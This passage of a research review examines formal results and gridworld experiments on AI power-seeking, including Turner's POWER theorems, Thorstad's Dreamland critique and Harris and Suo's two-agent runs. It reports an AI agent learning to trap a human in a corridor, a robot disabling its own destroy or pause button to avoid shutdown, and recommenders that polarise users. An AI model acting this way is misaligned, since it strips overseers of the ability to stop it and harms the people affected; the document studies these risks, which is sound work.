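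Turner replied that the agent can reach some of the same states whether it stays or moves on, so the choice is not a fork. Turner agreed that the paper needed to explain this better, but also saw the example as support for the theory's claim about shutdown. An agent in state 1 ends up in state 5 for only one goal in five, so most optimal policies never enter it.

In the diagram, most goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, and most also lead it to give up POWER on the way. The example separates two claims that are easy to confuse, one about where optimal agents finish and one about what they do next. Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 imply the first, but they imply the second only when the agent is at a fork.

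Ofer's wider complaint was that readers have to work through about twenty definitions to find out which environments the main claim covers. Ofer thought the paper should describe those environments simply and explain why they matter. Turner accepted the first point. On the second, Turner replied that the theorems had been useful for nearly every environment Turner had wanted to reason about. That reply is hard to weigh, because someone thinking about shutdown will mostly think of forks.

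### Noise, loops and reversible moves

Ofer also listed four kinds of environment where the theorems do not apply or may not:

- environments with randomness, in general
- environments with cycles, other than staying in a terminal state
- states where the agent can take an action and then undo it
- states where only the less powerful action leads to a cycle of a certain length

The second item is more a warning than a rule, since the results still apply to the left–right diagram, which has cycles on both sides. Cycles are a problem when they let the agent reach the same states by different routes, as reversible moves do.

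If an agent can step left and then step back, whatever it could have reached by going right is still available. Comparing the two moves by what they lead to therefore makes little sense, and the POWER of the resulting states hardly differs. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. So for most steps across an open room, the theorems don't predict which way a patient agent will go. Ofer's third item is too strong as a statement about all the results, though, because Corollary 6.14 has no condition about reversibility. If the room also contains an off switch, the corollary still implies that, at γ = 1, most goals lead the agent to finish somewhere other than Off.

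The fourth item arises because Theorem 6.13 requires an exact copy. Suppose one door leads to two states between which the agent must alternate, and another leads to a hundred states, in any of which it can stay. Renaming states cannot turn alternating between two states into staying in one, so the second door does not offer a copy of the first, and the theorem does not apply. Even so, with uniformly distributed rewards and a patient agent, the first door is optimal for only about 0.04% of goals.

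Randomness can cause a more serious failure. In Ofer's version of Pac-Man, at least one ghost always moves at random. Running into a ghost leads to one final screen with certainty. If Pac-Man survives, no policy can guarantee a particular final screen, because the screen shows where the ghosts are. The options available after surviving therefore include no copy of immediate death, so the argument for ordinary Pac-Man does not carry over.

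In a smaller case, the agent begins at Start and can switch itself off for good or pull one of two levers. The first lever leads to terminal state A nine times in ten and otherwise to terminal state B, and the second reverses these odds. With perfectly reliable levers and uniform rewards, a patient agent should pull a lever for 67% of goals. The unreliable levers lower this only slightly, to 63%.

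But the theorem makes a claim about every orbit, and that claim is now false. One counterexample is the orbit of reward functions that give 0 to one state and 1 to every other. If the 0 is on Off, pulling a lever is better. If it is on A or B, switching off is better, because it gives 1 per step while the best lever averages 0.9. If it is on Start, the two are equal in the long run. Switching off is therefore better in two cases and pulling a lever in only one. With reliable levers, the A and B cases would have been ties.

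Turner and colleagues say that their results formally cover random environments but that "irregular stochasticity" can make the required similarity hard to satisfy. They hope for a future theorem about sets that are almost similar. The levers suggest that such a theorem would need a weaker notion of "most", perhaps one that averages over goals instead of requiring a majority in every orbit.

### The vase

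The longest disagreement concerned an example in which an agent crosses a room containing a vase. Turner and colleagues write that the agent will tend to avoid immediately breaking the vase, because breaking it strictly reduces the agent's options. The agent can break an intact vase later but cannot mend a broken one.

Ofer raised two objections. Many goals have nothing to do with the vase, and an agent with such a goal has no reason to be careful. Also, each goal that favours keeping the vase intact has a mirror image that favours breaking it, which we get by swapping "intact" and "broken" in the description of every state. Turner replied that the claim was about breaking the vase at once. Most agents may well break it eventually, depending on how many final states of each kind there are. Turner also conceded having left the scenario underspecified.

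Two small models show what the disagreement turns on. In both, the agent can smash the vase on entering or walk past it.

In the first, walking past the vase leads to Intact, where the agent can stay or still smash it. Smashing the vase leads to the same Broken state no matter when the agent does it. Smashing at once is therefore optimal whenever Broken has a higher reward than Intact. With uniform rewards, this is true for half of all goals, at every γ.

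In the second model, an early smash and a late smash lead to different states, perhaps because the pieces lie in different parts of the room. The patient agent that walks past can now choose between Intact and Broken Late, while the agent that smashes at once can reach only Broken Early. Walking past is optimal for two thirds of goals. Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount factor, because staying in Intact is a copy of staying in Broken Early and the two sides share no states.

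Ofer's symmetry holds in the first model and Turner's claim holds in the second. The models differ only in whether two kinds of vase breakage count as one state or two.

### Shapes and coordinates

Ofer's point about indifferent goals raises the question of whether designers would specify the goals that the orbit argument counts, which Turner took up in later work. The argument treats every rearrangement of rewards among states as a possible goal. In practice, designers reward features they can observe, such as eating dots in Pac-Man or scoring touchdowns in football. Most rearrangements of such a reward function would be so complicated, with a high reward for one screen and a low one for its neighbour, that nobody would write them down.

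Turner examined a grid of six cells in which the agent starts in the middle and can stay in any cell. To the left are a plain cell and, beyond it, a triangle. To the right are another plain cell and, beyond it, a circle and a star. If each cell has its own reward, the agent can settle in three places on the right and two on the left, and the theorem guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favours going right.

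Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, and plain cells give no reward. A goal then consists of three weights, one per shape. The right side has two of the three shapes. For any choice of weights, at least two thirds of the ways to rearrange them among the shapes make going right optimal, counting ties. Here the coarser description strengthens the guarantee.

The choice of features used to describe an environment can weaken the tendency for goals to favour survival. Turner gives the example of a description with only two features, one for being dead and one for being alive. The possible goals then split one to one between survival and death. If the same environment is described state by state, the split might be a thousand to one in favour of survival.

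Coordinates can remove the symmetry altogether. In one grid, the agent starts at (0, 0) and can go left to (−1, 0) and then optionally to (−1, −1), or right to (1, 0) and then optionally to (1, 1). If each cell has its own reward, the two sides are copies of each other, and every orbit splits evenly. The split is also even if we mark the left end with a triangle and the right end with a circle and base the reward on shape, because swapping the two shapes' weights swaps the sides.

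But suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, αx + βy. The only way to rearrange it is to swap α and β. If both are −1, the agent goes left, because (−1, −1) is worth 2 and everything on the right has negative value. Swapping equal weights changes nothing, so the agent goes left for the whole orbit. If both are 1, it goes right for the whole orbit. There is no general tendency, and the agent's choice depends on which weights a designer is likely to choose.

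Turner's condition for a symmetry to survive a change of description is that exchanging the states and then describing them gives the same result as describing them and then exchanging the features. The condition holds for shapes, because exchanging the two ends turns a triangle into a circle, and so does exchanging the labels. It fails for coordinates, because exchanging the ends takes (−1, −1) to (1, 1), but exchanging x and y leaves (−1, −1) unchanged. A swap also cannot support a claim about plausible goals if it turns a plausible goal into one that nobody would give an agent.

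### Goals about the agent's own actions

In another of Turner's examples, the tendency disappears. The agent watches a small black-and-white image through a webcam and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning it can keep choosing pixels but its choices no longer affect what it sees.

With four pixels and three steps, we can compare flipping pixel 1 first, which kills the agent, with flipping pixel 2 first, which does not. The number of possible outcomes depends on what the goal takes into account:

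| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The final image, and whether the agent is dead | 1 | 7 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 16 |
| The whole sequence of images and actions | 16 | 16 |

If the goal concerns the sequence of images, death leaves one possible future, while survival leaves sixteen because the agent chooses among four pixels twice more. We can exchange the death sequence with any of the sixteen, so at least 16/17 of each orbit favours survival, counting ties. For goals about the final image, the fraction is at least 7/8. The number of sequences grows quickly, exceeding a million after eleven steps, but four pixels never allow more than sixteen final images.

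If goals can depend on actions as well as on what the screen shows, the dead agent has as many possible futures as the living one. It still makes two choices, each among four pixels, and a goal can value each of the sixteen combinations differently even though the screen never changes. Swapping these sixteen futures with the living agent's sixteen turns every goal that favours death into one that favours survival, and vice versa, so every orbit splits evenly. The same holds for any two first moves in a deterministic environment, because each sequence of actions counts as a separate outcome. Turner concluded that the typical optimal policy for such goals would look like random twitching.

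When utility can depend on everything the agent does, most goals in the collection are ones few people would want an agent to have, such as pressing pixel 3 and then pixel 2 while dead. Excluding them requires a judgement about which goals are reasonable. Turner concludes that convergent instrumental goals come from caring about what happens in the world rather than about one's own actions. Even this depends on how the environment is described. If the screen displays the agent's last action, a goal about images is also a goal about actions, and the tendency vanishes again.

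### The Dreamland Problem

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses the theorem to argue against the conclusion that people usually draw from it. The paper replaces the terminal state of the left–right diagram with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can go from any state to any other in a single step, and every state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

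If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on either side. (The agent must also be able to stay in each Dreamland state, or staying in R1 would have no counterpart there.) By Proposition 6.9, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland over going left or going right, at every discount factor. For a patient agent with independent uniform rewards, the effect grows quickly with the number of states:

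| States in Dreamland | Share of goals for which entering is optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 (the original terminal state) | 24% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 97% |

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, then the danger is easy to remove, since we could teach AI systems about Dreamland and let them enter it. Thorstad calls this a failure of "threat durability", because a threat with a simple technical fix poses little existential risk.

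Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a hundred dream states are worth no more to the agent than one, it should not matter that shutdown is only one state, and we can infer little about shutdown from the shape of the graph. Thorstad separately objects that permuted goals are weak evidence of how a given agent will behave.

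The Dreamland argument uses the theorem rather than refuting it, and the 97% is correct when rewards are drawn independently for each state. If we instead draw one reward and give it to all hundred dream states, entering is optimal for 24% of goals, as with the original terminal state. The orbit argument also fails for these goals, because exchanging the reward of one dream state with that of R1 would produce a goal that distinguishes between dreams, which we have excluded.

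The first horn of the dilemma seems weak. An agent that wants to make paperclips has no reason to enter Dreamland, however many states we put there, because counting sheep in any order makes no paperclips. The fix would work only on agents whose goals concern their own dreams.

The second horn is stronger, but the graph still matters. Suppose we replace the terminal state with a loop of a hundred states that the agent must go round forever without any choices. The loop has as many states as Dreamland, but a patient agent gets only their average reward, and entering is optimal for about one goal in ten. Dividing shutdown into more states makes it attractive only if the agent can choose among them and its goal distinguishes between them. The graph's arrows determine whether the agent can choose, but the theorem takes as given whether its goal distinguishes between the states.

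The same question applies to the states where the agent stays on. The usual argument about shutdown counts these as many states and shutdown as one, which assumes that most goals distinguish between the futures of a running agent. This is plausible for goals about the outside world, because a running agent can bring about many different outcomes, while a switched-off agent can no longer influence which one occurs. But this is an argument about which kinds of goals to expect, and anyone who applies the theorem to a real system has to make it separately.

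## Power computed across gridworlds, for one agent and for two

In a maze or an open room, an agent can usually undo its last move, so we can seldom use the theorems of Turner and colleagues to compare one move with another. But POWER still has a definite value in every cell, and a computer can calculate it. Harris and Suo (2022) did so in *Instrumental convergence* for several grids, first with one agent and then with two. They wrote their series of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, to investigate whether AI systems that learn faster than people will compete with us by default.

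### One agent in a maze

For one agent, the program draws a reward for every cell, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and uses value iteration to find each cell's optimal value under those rewards. It then applies the POWER formula, averaging over many draws. The agents do not learn from experience, although Harris and Suo describe them as trained. Harris and Suo released their software, POWERplay, so others can repeat the runs or change the grid.

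The agent can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right, unless a wall is in the way. On a 3×3 grid, POWER is highest in the centre. In a maze with 31 open cells, a very short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01) has the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. Cells of the same type have about the same POWER.

We can predict this pattern by hand. When γ is near 0, only the next reward matters, so the agent chooses the cell with the highest reward among those it can occupy next. The largest of n uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). At a dead end the agent has two choices, staying or going back, so POWER is about 2/3. It has three choices in a corridor, where POWER is about 3/4, and four at a three-way junction, where POWER is about 4/5.

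At γ = 0.99, the highest values lie instead in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris and Suo compare two junctions with four choices each. The agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom right of the maze from the first junction, but it can reach any cell from the second in seven steps or fewer. The short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both, while the far-sighted agent has more at the second. An irregular grid of 220 cells gives the same result, with many local peaks at γ = 0.1 and a few central ones at γ = 0.99. Harris and Suo conclude that POWER concentrates in fewer, more central cells as the agent's planning horizon grows.

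### The 3×3 grid by hand

Harris and Suo print each cell's POWER on their heat maps. On the 3×3 grid we can also calculate it by hand, which shows why the values differ between cells. The figures below are our own calculations using the POWER formula, not Harris and Suo's results.

| Cell | Choices at the next step | γ → 0 | γ = 0.99 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 0.750 | 0.896 | 0.900 |
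| Edge | 4 | 0.800 | 0.897 | 0.900 |
| Centre | 5 | 0.833 | 0.899 | 0.900 |

The γ → 0 column again follows the n/(n + 1) rule. As γ approaches 1, the agent walks to the best of the nine cells and stays there, and the rewards it collects on the way become negligible. The largest of nine uniform draws averages 9/10, so POWER approaches 9/10 wherever the agent starts.

At γ = 0.99, the time an agent takes to reach the best cell still lowers its POWER slightly. An agent in the centre can reach five of the nine cells in one step. If the best cell is a corner, which has probability 4/9, the agent must first step onto an edge cell. It can choose between two, and the better one's reward is on average 0.3 lower than the corner's. The expected loss is therefore 4/9 × 0.3, or about 0.13. One step has a weight of 1 − γ in POWER, so this lowers POWER from 0.9 by about 0.0013. The expected loss is about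 0.26 for an agent that starts on an edge and 0.38 for one that starts in a corner.

The centre's lead over a corner thus shrinks from 0.083 to about 0.002. A far-sighted agent that starts in the centre instead of a corner gains about 0.25 in total discounted reward, on a total of about 90.

In any such grid, one cell's lead in POWER over another must shrink as γ approaches 1. Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues shows that when moves are reversible, the POWER of neighbouring cells differs by at most 1 − γ. An agent in the worse cell can step to the better one and follow the best plan from there, so it loses at most one step's reward. With uniform rewards, that step yields 1/2 on average, which halves the limit to 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Cells ten steps apart can therefore differ by at most 0.05.

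The colours of the heat maps can hide how small the differences in POWER are. Harris and Suo animate the maze as γ rises from 0.01 to 0.99, and each frame has its own colour scale, from the lowest value in that frame to the highest. On the 3×3 grid, this method would give a spread of 0.002 the same range of colours as a spread of 0.083. Harris and Suo disclose the rescaling in a footnote and say that their claim is about relative POWER. But they also suggest that concentration hints at competition between far-sighted agents over a few valuable cells. If agents can move freely, the patient ones have very little to gain from holding those cells, relative to everything else they will collect.

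Another footnote makes a small error in stating that POWER always increases with the planning horizon because optimal value does. POWER also includes the factor (1 − γ)/γ, which falls as γ rises, so POWER can fall even as optimal value rises. In the left–right diagram, where the agent can't stay in L2, the POWER of L1 drops from 0.652 at γ = 0.1 to 0.583 as γ approaches 1. The footnote's claim does hold in these grids, because the agent can stay in any cell and so never has to leave a good one.

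### A human and an AI on the same grid

POWER is harder to define for two agents, because the best policy for each depends on what the other does. Defining it at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither agent gains by changing only its own, may not give a single value, because there may be several equilibria. Harris and Suo avoid this by letting the agents optimise in turn. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for an AI system.

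1. Draw a reward function for H and another for A.
2. Compute H's optimal policy on the assumption that A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's policy and compute A's optimal policy against it.
4. Compute the value that each agent gets under these two policies, from every combination of positions, and average over many draws.

Each agent's POWER is then its average value, adjusted as before:

POWER_H(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

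and likewise for A. Here s is a joint state, meaning the positions of both agents, so a 3×3 grid has 81 of them. V_H is the value of H's frozen policy now that A has optimised. That policy was optimal only while A moved at random, so H's POWER no longer measures the best H could do.

The procedure represents a person (H) who first learns to live in a world without advanced AI, and an AI system (A) that then learns so fast that the person seems not to learn at all. A knows exactly what H will do, and H never adapts to A. Harris and Suo accept that this setup suits the extreme case of a dominant AI system better than any transition towards it.

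Two correlations describe the results for two agents. The correlation between the agents' rewards measures how similar their goals are. The correlation between their POWERs across all joint states measures whether the same situations are good for both.

When both agents have the same reward function, the second correlation must be exactly 1 because, as Harris and Suo point out, the agents receive the same reward at every step. H has a POWER of 0.9139 when H is in the centre and A is in a corner, but 0.9206 when A is in the centre and H is in a corner. An aligned A that knows H's policy makes better use of the central position than H does.

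When the two reward functions are independent, H instead has less POWER if A is in the centre. A's own POWER is highest in the centre and hardly depends on where H is. The correlation between their POWERs is about −0.5 even though their goals are unrelated, which Harris and Suo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

Harris and Suo also tried partly aligned goals, giving the agents identical rewards in some fraction of draws and independent rewards in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWERs rises from −0.5 and reaches zero when the correlation between their rewards is about 0.2. They interpret that reward correlation as the amount of alignment work needed to overcome the default. However, with this way of mixing goals, each state's POWER is a weighted average of its values in the two extreme cases, so those values determine the whole curve. Harris and Suo note that a different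 mixing method would give a different curve.

### Where the negative correlation comes from

In these first runs, the agents can occupy the same cell, and neither can block the other. A's position still affects H because, according to a footnote, the program draws a separate reward for every joint state rather than for every cell. When A moves, the rewards change for all the cells H could go to next.

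For example, suppose γ is close to 0, H can choose between two cells, and A cannot move. H picks the larger of two rewards and gets 2/3 on average, while A has no choice and gets 1/2 on average.

If A can also choose between two cells, there are four joint states, each with its own reward for H. H expects A to move at random, so it picks the cell with the better average reward over A's two positions. Averages vary less than single draws, so the better of the two averages has an expected value of only 37/60, or about 0.617. A knows where H will go and picks the better of its own two rewards, which has an expected value of 2/3.

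| | H's POWER | A's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| A cannot move | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| A chooses between two cells | 0.617 | 0.667 |

An extra option for A raises A's POWER and lowers H's, so the two are negatively correlated. H's position hardly affects A because a short-sighted A picks the best of its own options wherever H is.

The same reasoning gives values close to those Harris and Suo report for the maze. At γ = 0.1, they report that H's POWER is 0.680 when A is in a particular corridor cell and 0.653 when A is at a junction. If H has four choices, the limit as γ approaches 0 is about 0.673 with A in a corridor and 0.649 with A at a junction.

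If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, the effect would disappear, because H's POWER would depend only on H's position and A's only on A's, so the correlation between them across all pairs of positions would be zero. The misalignment in the runs without blocking therefore comes from assuming that each agent cares, in an arbitrary way, where the other one is. The assumption isn't absurd, since people do care what others around them are doing. But the result depends heavily on it, and Harris and Suo call the result remarkable because it appears without any physical interaction.

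### Blocking the corridor

In the last set of runs, the agents may not occupy the same cell, so one can stand in the other's way. The maze then has 930 joint states instead of 961. The goals are independent throughout, and the correlations between the agents' POWERs are:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

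The new rule makes short-sighted agents less misaligned and far-sighted agents more so. The first effect occurs because agents next to each other each block one of the other's moves, which lowers both agents' POWER in the same joint states and so makes their POWERs more similar. H's POWER falls from 0.680 to 0.640 when A is beside H in the corridor, but only from 0.653 to 0.651 when A is at the junction.

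The second effect comes from a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. At γ = 0.99, H has unusually low POWER in two cells of this corridor when A is close enough to block the exit. A has its highest POWER anywhere in the maze in those same situations. In the example that Harris and Suo enlarge, A is still two steps away from being able to block H, so the option of trapping H is valuable to A before A uses it.

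This result surprised Harris and Suo. While trying different discount factors, they noticed that the sign of corridor blocking appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. They did not publish the data for this observation, and they list such sudden changes as a subject for further study.

A's incentive to trap H probably also depends on the joint rewards. If A's reward depends on where H is, A can benefit from holding H in one place. If it depended only on A's own position, H would matter to A only as an obstacle, and guarding the exit would keep A away from most of the cells where its reward might be high. A run in which each agent's reward depends only on its own cell could test this, using POWERplay's public code.

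### Are the runs evidence for instrumental convergence?

The single-agent results follow from the definition of POWER. An agent at a junction can choose among more cells, and an agent in the middle is closer to whichever cell turns out to be best, so both have more POWER, and a run could show otherwise only if the program had a mistake. Harris and Suo describe their results as "direct experimental evidence" for the instrumental convergence thesis, which is too strong for the single-agent results.

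The runs cover cases that the theorems leave out. Proposition 6.6 ranks two states if one offers a copy of the other's options, but it cannot rank the corner and the centre of the 3×3 grid. To apply it, we would have to rearrange the nine cells so that every route from the corner became a route from the centre, but any rearrangement that keeps neighbouring cells adjacent moves corners to corners. In a grid of 220 cells, calculation is also the only practical way to find which cells have the most POWER.

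The two-agent results go further beyond the theorems, which concern a single agent in a fixed environment. The theorems don't imply that a no-overlap rule would lower the correlation for patient agents and raise it for impatient ones, or that a particular corridor would become a trap. These new findings came from the computed run, and the heat maps then showed the mechanism behind them.

Even so, the thesis is about what agents will do, but Harris and Suo report only how valuable each situation is. As the one-way street showed, most optimal policies may move away from states with high POWER. The program computes A's policy for every draw, so it could also count how often A goes to the corridor and traps H. That proportion would be much closer to a test of the thesis than a correlation across all 930 joint states, many of which the agents may rarely visit. Like the rescaled colours, a correlation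 also doesn't show how large the differences in POWER are.

In their discussion of limitations, Harris and Suo say that they offer existence proofs and anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study, and that they present only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They used uniform rewards throughout, although real rewards are sparser. The random policy they gave A in the second step also matters, because in early tests a deterministic one tended to leave H more vulnerable once A had optimised.

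### Human power as the AI system's goal

Later work instead made human power the quantity that an AI system tries to increase. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) start from a set of possible goals for a person, each an event such as reaching a certain cell. For each goal, they estimate the probability that the person would succeed if trying to achieve it, allowing for human error. They square these probabilities, add the squares and take the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

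A person who can reliably achieve any one of k goals therefore has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring the probabilities makes reliability count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes gives one bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, gives four goals a probability of 1/2 each, so the squares add up to 1 and the person has zero bits of power. POWER averages expected rewards, so it does not favor certainty in this way.

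Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. Every open cell counts as a possible goal, and the robot does not know which one the person wants. In all five Q-learning training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The runs show that the algorithm can find a sequence of helpful steps when only the result increases human power. But with one person, one key and one door, the robot had little opportunity to increase the measure in a way the person would dislike.

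In a successor paper, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replaced this experiment with propositions about models small enough to solve by hand, and left empirical tests to a companion paper. In one model, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. If β measures how reliably the person chooses, the chance of picking the intended option out of k is e^β/(e^β + k − 1). With squared probabilities, power is greatest at k = e^β − 1. For β = 2 that is about six options:

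| Options offered | Chance of picking the intended one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible, because empowerment takes no account of human mistakes.

Another model gives the robot a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. For most parameter values, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because it could never help the person again if it were destroyed. It also disables the pause button if it expects the person to use either button too often or to lose too much while it is paused. The robot avoids shutdown while pursuing a single goal that many people would consider benign, so this result doesn't depend on counting goals. Heitzig and Potham list shutdown avoidance among the possible side effects and say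 it is unclear whether we should consider it undesirable.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare Heitzig and Potham's measure of power with empowerment in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They link the two through goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that goal revelation never exceeds empowerment and has a lower bound that rises with the person's power.

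They then computed all three quantities for 50,000 random states. In each state, the person takes one of eight actions, which lead to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. The inequalities are mathematically guaranteed, so the fact that they held in every state only checks the program. The run also measured the sizes of the quantities, which the inequalities don't determine. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits.

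For each group of 50 states, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues checked whether the measures gave the same best state. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed in 58% of groups, and goal revelation and the floor agreed in 42%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. Their random states also make agreement more likely, because every outcome is one of the person's possible goals.

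That advantage disappears in a constructed example. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot policy blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven irrelevant switches, while the other freezes the switches and makes every goal achievable. The person's empowerment is 9 bits under the first policy and 3.7 bits under the second, so a robot that maximised it would choose the policy that blocks every goal.

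### Helping one person at another's expense

Measures of one person's power also leave out other people's power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put three agents on 5×5 grids: an assistant, the user it helps and a bystander. The user and the bystander walk towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and boxes can block their way. Yang and colleagues measured how much the bystander's actions influence its own later position, using a variant of empowerment based on the agents' actual behaviour. They compared the result with its value when the assistant acted at random.

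Unlike Harris and Suo, they trained the assistant with a learning algorithm. One version learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander lost influence in these shares of grids, with 100 grids per row:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
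| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants engaged in a form of corridor blocking. In one grid, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal. In another, the assistant arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. An assistant that could move any box left the bystander shut in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

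Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it does little more than add up losses and gains. If the assistant often chooses actions that reduce the bystander's influence, and these losses exceed any gains elsewhere, the bystander loses influence overall. The percentages cannot be derived from the theorem. They come from the training runs, which also show that the assistant's objective matters most when the assistant can do the most.

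The lower percentages need careful reading because Yang and colleagues count any loss of influence, however small. An assistant that helped the bystander as often as it harmed it would score about 50%, so 27% means that the bystander usually did no worse than with a random assistant. The baseline may also change from row to row. In the last row, a random assistant sometimes freezes the bystander for no reason, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless. The 96% is stronger evidence of harm, since those assistants left the bystander with less influence than random freezing did in nearly every grid.

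## Control incentives in causal diagrams and the off-switch game

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern how many goals favour an action. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead takes a single goal and identifies which parts of the world that goal gives an agent a reason to influence. It does this by tracing arrows on a diagram of causes and effects, without using any probabilities or rewards.

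### Tracing a path to utility

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node is something the agent chooses, a chance node is some other fact about the world, and a utility node is a quantity the agent tries to maximise. Each node is a variable with several possible values, such as a user's opinions, whereas a node in an MDP diagram is a state the agent can be in. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before choosing.

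Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends posts. Its designers want it to earn clicks by matching posts to the user's interests, but not by using polarising posts to make the user more predictable.

| Variable | Type | What it directly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Chance | The system's model of the user, influenced opinions |
| Model of the user | Chance | Posts shown |
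| Posts shown | Decision | Influenced opinions, clicks |
| Influenced opinions | Chance | Clicks |
| Clicks | Utility | Nothing |

Suppose the agent could choose its influence on a variable X separately from all the other effects of its decision. If that choice could change its expected utility, the agent has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on X. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

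E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where X_d is the value X would take under some decision d, while everything else follows from the optimal policy.

Their Theorem 18 replaces this calculation with a check of the diagram's arrows. A diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to utility. In the example, a path runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. It can have no such incentive for the original opinions, even though controlling them would be useful, because no directed path runs to them from the posts.

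If no directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so the agent cannot gain utility by influencing X. Everitt and colleagues prove the converse by showing that, for any diagram with such a path, some choice of probabilities and utilities creates an incentive. "Admits" therefore means that an incentive is possible, though other probabilities and utilities for the same diagram may produce none.

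Under this rule, the designers could remove the incentive by rewarding the system for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The diagram would then have no arrow from influenced opinions to utility. The posts may still change the user's opinions as a side effect, which the definition does not count as an incentive. The model must also predict the clicks of the original user, or earlier posts will still affect the reward through the model.

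The rule is most useful when it excludes a possible incentive. Everitt and colleagues note that a single decision can represent the choice of a whole policy in an MDP. But if every state has a reward, as in the model of Turner and colleagues, every state the policy can affect is on a path to utility. The rule then allows for an incentive to influence any of these states, so it cannot single out the off switch.

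### One diagram with three sets of numbers

The diagram leaves much undetermined, as a small example of our own shows. A recommender chooses between a calm post, which gets 5 clicks, and a provocative one, which gets 4. The provocative post also hardens the user's opinions, which may bring extra clicks later.

| Extra clicks from hardened opinions | Calm post | Provocative post | Control incentive on opinions? | Optimal post |
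|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | No | Calm |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | Yes | Calm |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | Yes | Provocative |

The arrows are the same in every row. With 0.5 extra clicks, the incentive exists because the calm post would earn 5.5 clicks if the user's opinions were already hardened. But the only way to harden them loses a full click, so the optimal recommender does not do it. An incentive in this sense therefore need not affect what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strength of different incentives, and that anyone using the diagrams must already know the causal relationships.

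### A recommender that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies the method to a recommender and then trains one. It starts with a typical MDP for the task, whose state records the user's recent clicks. A diagram with only these states, the recommendations and the rewards has no variable for the user's opinions, so it cannot show an incentive to change them.

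They use an example to argue that this diagram needs a hidden variable for the user's interests. Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender's state is the same for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Adding the hidden variable creates a path from a recommendation, through the user's interests, to later clicks.

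Kasirzadeh and Evans say that this path is necessary but not sufficient for what they call user tampering. To see whether an algorithm would learn to tamper, they simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations per episode, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A simulated user's chance of clicking on each source is fixed, except that users who lean left or right become more likely to click on their own side's posts after seeing one from the opposing side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this effect from research on social media but describe their version as greatly simplified.

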